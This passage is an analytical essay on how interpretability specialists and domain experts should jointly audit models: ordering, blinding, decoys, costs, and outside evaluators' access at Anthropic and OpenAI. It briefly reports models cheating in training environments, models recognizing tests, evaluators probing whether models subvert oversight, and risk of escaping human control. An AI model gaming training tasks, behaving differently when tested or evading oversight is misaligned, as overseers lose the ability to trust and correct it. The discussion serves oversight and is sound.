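An expert's surprise belongs in this record, but it is weak evidence for any one explanation. Suppose that 60% of the cues models use or appear to use are valid signs familiar to the field, 25% are shortcuts, 12% are artifacts of the method and 3% are new knowledge. Suppose also that these surprise an expert 5%, 60%, 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. If a cue surprises the expert, the chance that it is a shortcut rises from 25% to 47%, that it is an artifact from 12% to 34%, and that it is new knowledge from 3% to 9%.

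With these invented numbers, an expert's surprise is a good reason to investigate, because it means the model is unlikely to be relying on a familiar valid sign. But an auditor who failed the model immediately would be wrong about the cue in almost a fifth of cases, where the cue is either new knowledge or a familiar sign the expert missed. If the auditor also treated artifacts as faults in the model, they would be wrong in over half of cases. Someone who announced a discovery whenever an expert was surprised would be wrong about nine times in ten.

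## Dividing the work: order, blinding, access and final say

An expert's reaction to a cue depends partly on when they see it and what they have heard about it. If an interpretability specialist tells a dermatologist that a model uses some cue to detect melanoma, the dermatologist will probably look for a reason why that makes sense. The same people auditing the same model could therefore reach different conclusions if they worked in a different order.

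### Three ways to order the work

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists find cues, then experts judge them | Can turn up cues nobody suspected | Experts rationalize the cues they see |
| Experts state hypotheses, then specialists test them | Few tests, so few chance findings | Cues missing from the experts' list go untested |
| Both groups work on the same cases throughout | They can correct misunderstandings at once | Their judgements stop being independent |

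When interpretability specialists go first, they can find cues like the bluish tint in Pahde and colleagues' melanoma classifier. Dermatologists then have to judge whether the cue is valid, which is hard because nearly everything visible on skin has some connection with disease. In DeGrave's audit, even hair and skin texture had a possible medical explanation. A good dermatologist could probably think of one for a meaningless cue too, so being able to explain a cue is weak evidence that it is valid.

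A wide search also produces chance findings. If specialists test 200 features that the model doesn't use, and count any effect significant at the 5% level, about 10 will appear significant by chance. If experts instead name eight features beforehand and the model uses none of them, the expected number of false findings is 0.4.

But the audit will then test only those eight suspects. Rahman and colleagues varied the seven structures on the dermatologists' checklist, so their audit could not have detected a classifier's response to a pink tint, however strong. The studies of surgeons and chemists found that experts also leave out much of what they use themselves. A dermatologist who never thinks about camera settings won't list them, and the audit will pass a classifier that depends on them.

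Working side by side avoids some of this, because either group can ask the other about a cue as soon as it turns up, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose a specialist and a dermatologist are each right 80% of the time about a yes-or-no question. If they answer separately and agree, they are right 94% of the time. If the second person adopts the first one's answer half of the time, that falls to 86%. If the second person always does so, it falls to 80%, the same as asking one person.

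A mixed order seems best for most audits. The experts list their suspicions before they see any results, while the specialists search the model without knowing what is on the list. The experts then judge all the cues blind, and the two groups meet only to discuss the ones they disagree about. The list also lets the auditors count how many cues the experts predicted. No study has compared this order with the alternatives in a joint audit, so the case for it rests on the arguments above.

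### What studies of real teams report

There is little research on how such teams work. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people at 20 companies about how they made models understandable to themselves and others. Seventeen described themselves as data scientists or machine learning engineers. The researchers sorted the people involved into three roles, model builders, model breakers and model consumers, and traced these roles through planning a model, building it and putting it into use.

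Hong and colleagues found that making sense of a model often involved people in different roles comparing their ideas of how it worked, which built trust between colleagues as well as trust in the model. They describe interpretability as something that people in an organization negotiate. That may be a fair description of a company, but negotiation is risky in an audit. A team can negotiate whether ink is an acceptable cue in a particular clinic, but it has to measure whether the network responds to ink, and colleagues who want to stay on good terms may agree on an answer too early.

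The study provides less evidence about the experts' side. Hong and colleagues started with acquaintances in industry and asked them to suggest others, so most interviewees built models for a living. Only one had the job title of medical doctor, and that person worked as a data scientist. None was a chemist or a security analyst. The interviews also record what people said about their teamwork, which may differ from what they did. They predate sparse autoencoders for language models and most of the tools auditors now use.

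Hong and colleagues cite two findings that are more directly relevant to the failures in the table. Bussone and colleagues found that users of clinical decision-support systems tended to rely on a model's recommendation over their own expertise. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often misused interpretability tools and trusted the results too much. If both tendencies carry over to audits, the specialist will overrate the heat map and the doctor will then defer to the specialist.

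Accounts of failed collaborations are scarce, presumably because few teams write them up. One concerns Anthropic's training environments, which are automatically scored tasks that a model practises on. Automated monitors flagged environments in which a model could cheat, and a person decided whether each flag was right. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as cheating and broken tasks. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been.

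Anthropic doesn't say how it discovered the wrong dismissals, how many there were, who the reviewers were or why they erred. Overwork is an obvious possible cause, and reviewers can also get into the habit of dismissing flags if most of them are false. Either way, the errors happened where a person had the final say and could overrule a correct warning. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. In a joint audit, reviewers could write down why they dismiss a flag, and a colleague could recheck a random sample of the dismissals.

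Another failure occurred at a handover, when a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left security tests with internet access despite prompts to the contrary. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that the test environment is sealed before every evaluation and to check that the task can be solved. It also wants prompts to express limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, because such claims can be false.

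The equivalent in a joint audit would be a trial run with a cue everyone understands, such as ink. If the dermatologist doesn't recognize ink in the photographs, something has probably gone wrong between the specialist's software and the dermatologist's screen.

### Blinding and decoys

Blinding means hiding information that could sway a judgement, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their pairs of pictures. A domain expert judging a feature inside a network shouldn't know how the model classified the photographs, what the interpretability specialist thinks the feature represents or how much the feature affects the output.

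Auditors can't hide the diagnosis or the clinic from a dermatologist, who needs to know both to judge whether sun-damaged skin is a valid reason for the diagnosis. They can first ask what a set of photographs has in common, then describe the intended use and ask whether the shared feature would be a good reason for the diagnosis. After that, they reveal what the model does and what the interpretability specialist believes, and ask about validity again. They keep every answer. If the dermatologist rejects 30 cues before the reveal and accepts 12 of them after it, the auditors should ask what changed. The specialist's theory may contain information that justifies the change, but if the only new fact is that the model uses the cue, the dermatologist is probably rationalizing.

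Interpretability specialists need blinding too. If they know that three dermatologists have flagged a feature, they may keep rerunning an ablation until it shows an effect. They can prevent this by choosing the method and threshold before they see the flags.

Blinding is hardest in cybersecurity because a transcript of a break-in reveals what the model did, and an analyst who knows the outcome will find it easy to say that the warning signs were clear. One remedy is to show the analyst each piece of the transcript separately, much as Anthropic gave single tool outputs to fresh copies of Mythos 5. An analyst who doesn't know that an attack followed can judge more fairly what a registration record, for example, implied at the time.

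Decoys are false items mixed in with the real ones. The simplest decoy for a melanoma classifier is a random set of photographs presented as if they all activated one feature. It should contain the same kinds of image as the real sets and about as many melanomas, or the experts will learn to spot it. A decoy can also be a genuine medical sign that the model ignores, which tests whether experts judge validity correctly when the sign has no effect on the model.

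Random decoys measure how readily an expert finds meaning in nothing. Suppose a dermatologist gives a medical name to 120 of 200 real features, or 60%, and to 12 of 40 decoys, or 30%. If the dermatologist would name 95% of the features that do have a medical meaning, and would name meaningless ones as often as decoys, the share *m* of meaningful features satisfies

0.60 = 0.95*m* + 0.30(1 − *m*),

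which gives *m* = 0.46. The dermatologist named 120 features, but only about 92 have a medical meaning. Forty decoys give a rough estimate. The true rate for decoys could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%, which puts *m* between about 55% and 30%.

The calculation corrects the total, but the auditors still need a prediction test on new photographs to find out which names are wrong. Decoys also take time, since an expert spends as long on a fake feature as on a real one.

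### An illustrative schedule

The numbers in this schedule are invented. An audit has 200 features to review, and three dermatologists each spend two minutes on every feature:

200 × 3 × 2 minutes = 1,200 minutes = 20 expert-hours.

Two minutes is slightly more than DeGrave's dermatologists needed for each pair of pictures. Adding 40 decoys brings the total to 24 hours. Showing each dermatologist 20 of the features a second time, to measure consistency, brings it to 26 hours. The total doesn't include the specialists' time or any discussion.

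The obvious way to reduce the work is to review fewer features. The table compares four plans, none of which includes decoys or repeats. It assumes that each dermatologist catches 80% of the shortcuts they see, that their mistakes are independent, and that the auditors investigate any feature that at least one dermatologist flags.

| Plan | Expert-hours | Chance of missing a given shortcut |
|---|---|---|
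| All three review all 200 features | 20 | 0.8% |
| All three review a random 50 | 5 | 75% |
| All three review the 30 features with the largest effects, plus a random 20 | 5 | 0.8% in the top 30, otherwise 88% |
| One reviews all 200, and the other two review the 40 that person flags, plus a random 20 | 10 hours 40 minutes | 18% |

Random sampling is a poor way to look for something rare. If four of the 200 features are shortcuts, a random sample of 50 will miss all four 31% of the time. Random sampling does work well for estimating a common rate, such as the share of features that have any medical meaning.

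Ranking features by effect is a much better use of five hours if the worst shortcuts have the largest effects, but they may not. A feature for pacemakers could have a tiny average effect, because few patients have a pacemaker, but change the result for nearly all who do. The specialists can reduce the risk of missing such a feature by ranking features by their largest effect on any group of patients as well as by their average effect.

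The last plan depends heavily on one person. It suits an audit with one very experienced dermatologist and two junior ones, provided that the junior ones don't know which features the senior one flagged. The 0.8% in the first row is also too low. Dermatologists who trained similarly will tend to overlook the same things, and if they all miss the same fifth of the shortcuts, the chance of missing one is 20% however many of them look. Letting any single flag count also produces more false flags. If each dermatologist wrongly flags 10% of the harmless features, together they will flag 27%.

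### What access outside evaluators get

Auditors can't do any of this without access to the model. They need its parameters for ablation and its training data to compare with experts' hypotheses. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators mostly study whether a model might work against its developers, but their contracts show what terms an auditor can get.

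Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, made the case for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators previously tested finished models shortly before release. By then, Apollo argues, a model may already have caused harm inside the company, and the evaluators learn little about the company's own monitoring. A finished model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested.

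Anthropic was the first of the two to give outside evaluators internal access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the six METR staff have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees.

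METR publishes its own reports. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. The Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among these categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers.

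The OpenAI programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, likewise says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

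| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Publication | Own reports, no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
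| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to comment on redactions | Can say whether they were justified | Can explain how they affect the conclusions | Can say if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

METR and Goodfire have different jobs at OpenAI, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will use interpretability tools to help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and the terms support that reading. Goodfire's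 work may still make models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent judgement on them.

Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. This restriction would matter a great deal in a joint audit, because much of what domain experts know comes out only in conversation. If a company's chemist remarked that a set of training reactions looked wrong, an auditor under this rule would need the company's formal attestation or separate evidence of the error before publishing it.

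*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw. For a clinical model, however, the published finding may describe a version no longer in use, so assessors should report which version they tested and when.

### Whether the arrangements include domain experts

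Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements with outside evaluators hardly provide for joint audits by interpretability specialists and domain experts. The expertise Anthropic lists as necessary for evaluators is in assessing frontier models and understanding how evaluations can go wrong. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, which comes closest to the kind of domain expert a joint audit would involve. But its evaluators other than METR get less access than METR does and more limited rights to publish. The scopes OpenAI has announced concern alignment and safeguards. They include interpretability specialists, through Goodfire, but no role for doctors, chemists or other experts in a model's field of use.

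Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Adding domain experts should be fairly easy, because they need much less access than the specialists. A dermatologist doing the blinded task needs a few thousand photographs and a form to fill in. The embedded specialists could prepare this material inside the company and send it out. The main obstacle would be privacy, because the photographs that best explain a feature may belong to patients or customers.

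Payment is a further problem. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm that will also place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. A hospital that commissions an audit of a model it has already bought has a similar conflict of interest. Practising doctors rarely have 20 spare hours, so somebody will have to pay them, and the auditors should disclose who did.

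### Who decides when the groups disagree

The two groups' views should carry different weight on different questions. If a dermatologist says "no classifier would use that" but a well-controlled ablation shows that this one does, the audit should accept the ablation result. If the dermatologists can defend hair as a reason for a diagnosis, their judgment should stand even if an interpretability specialist finds it ridiculous. The hospital or company that will answer for the consequences, rather than either group alone, must decide whether the clinic keeps the model, because that depends on the alternatives, the cost and the harm from mistakes.

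Many disputes don't divide so neatly. A specialist may consider an effect too small to matter while a dermatologist worries about the few patients for whom it is large. Before trying to settle such a dispute, it is worth checking whether it affects the decision. Let *H* be the harm from using a faulty model and *C* the cost of withholding a sound one. Withholding the model is better when the probability *p* that it is faulty satisfies

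*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose the specialist puts *p* at 10% and the dermatologist at 40%. If the harm is 20 times the cost, the threshold is about 5%, so both should want to withhold the model and they don't need to resolve their disagreement. If the harm is four times the cost, the threshold is 20%, and the decision depends on whose estimate is used. More testing is then worthwhile. If there is no time for it, a rule agreed before the audit is fairer than one that somebody proposes after seeing which side it favours.

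The auditors also need a way to escalate disputes with the developer. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the foundation linked to OpenAI. The committee also receives the unredacted report. A joint audit could copy this procedure, but would need to extend it to disputes about what the findings mean.

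### How a report can record a dispute

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a useful model. METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of one review, with an appendix explaining the differences, so readers can see how METR's view changed after Anthropic planned revisions to its report. In the updated version, METR lists the unpublished evidence it used, including five passages missing from the public report and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. It also tries to mark each conclusion that depends on such evidence.

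A later dispute was about wording. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but readers need the number to choose between them. Readers of an audit likewise need the underlying measurement when a specialist calls a feature "weak" and a dermatologist calls it "dangerous".

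Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without most of the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this matters because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore have no standard to check a company against, and the field can't develop one from judgements that nobody else can examine. Joint audits face a similar problem because, although dermatologists have guidelines for diagnosis, there is no agreed way to judge a network's features.

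An entry on a disputed feature should therefore give the measurement, each group's view and the reasons for it, and who made the final decision. An invented example might read:

> Feature 41 responds to brown spots on the skin around a lesion. Removing it lowers the melanoma score by 0.2 logits on average, and by 0.8 in patients over 70. While blinded to the model's use of these spots, one of three dermatologists accepted them as a reason to suspect melanoma. Two did after learning that the model uses them. The third says that doctors at this clinic already take age and sun exposure into account. The interpretability specialists consider the average effect negligible, but all three dermatologists object to the effect in older patients. The hospital will keep using the model for patients up to 70 and review the decision in six months, when it has results for 300 more patients.
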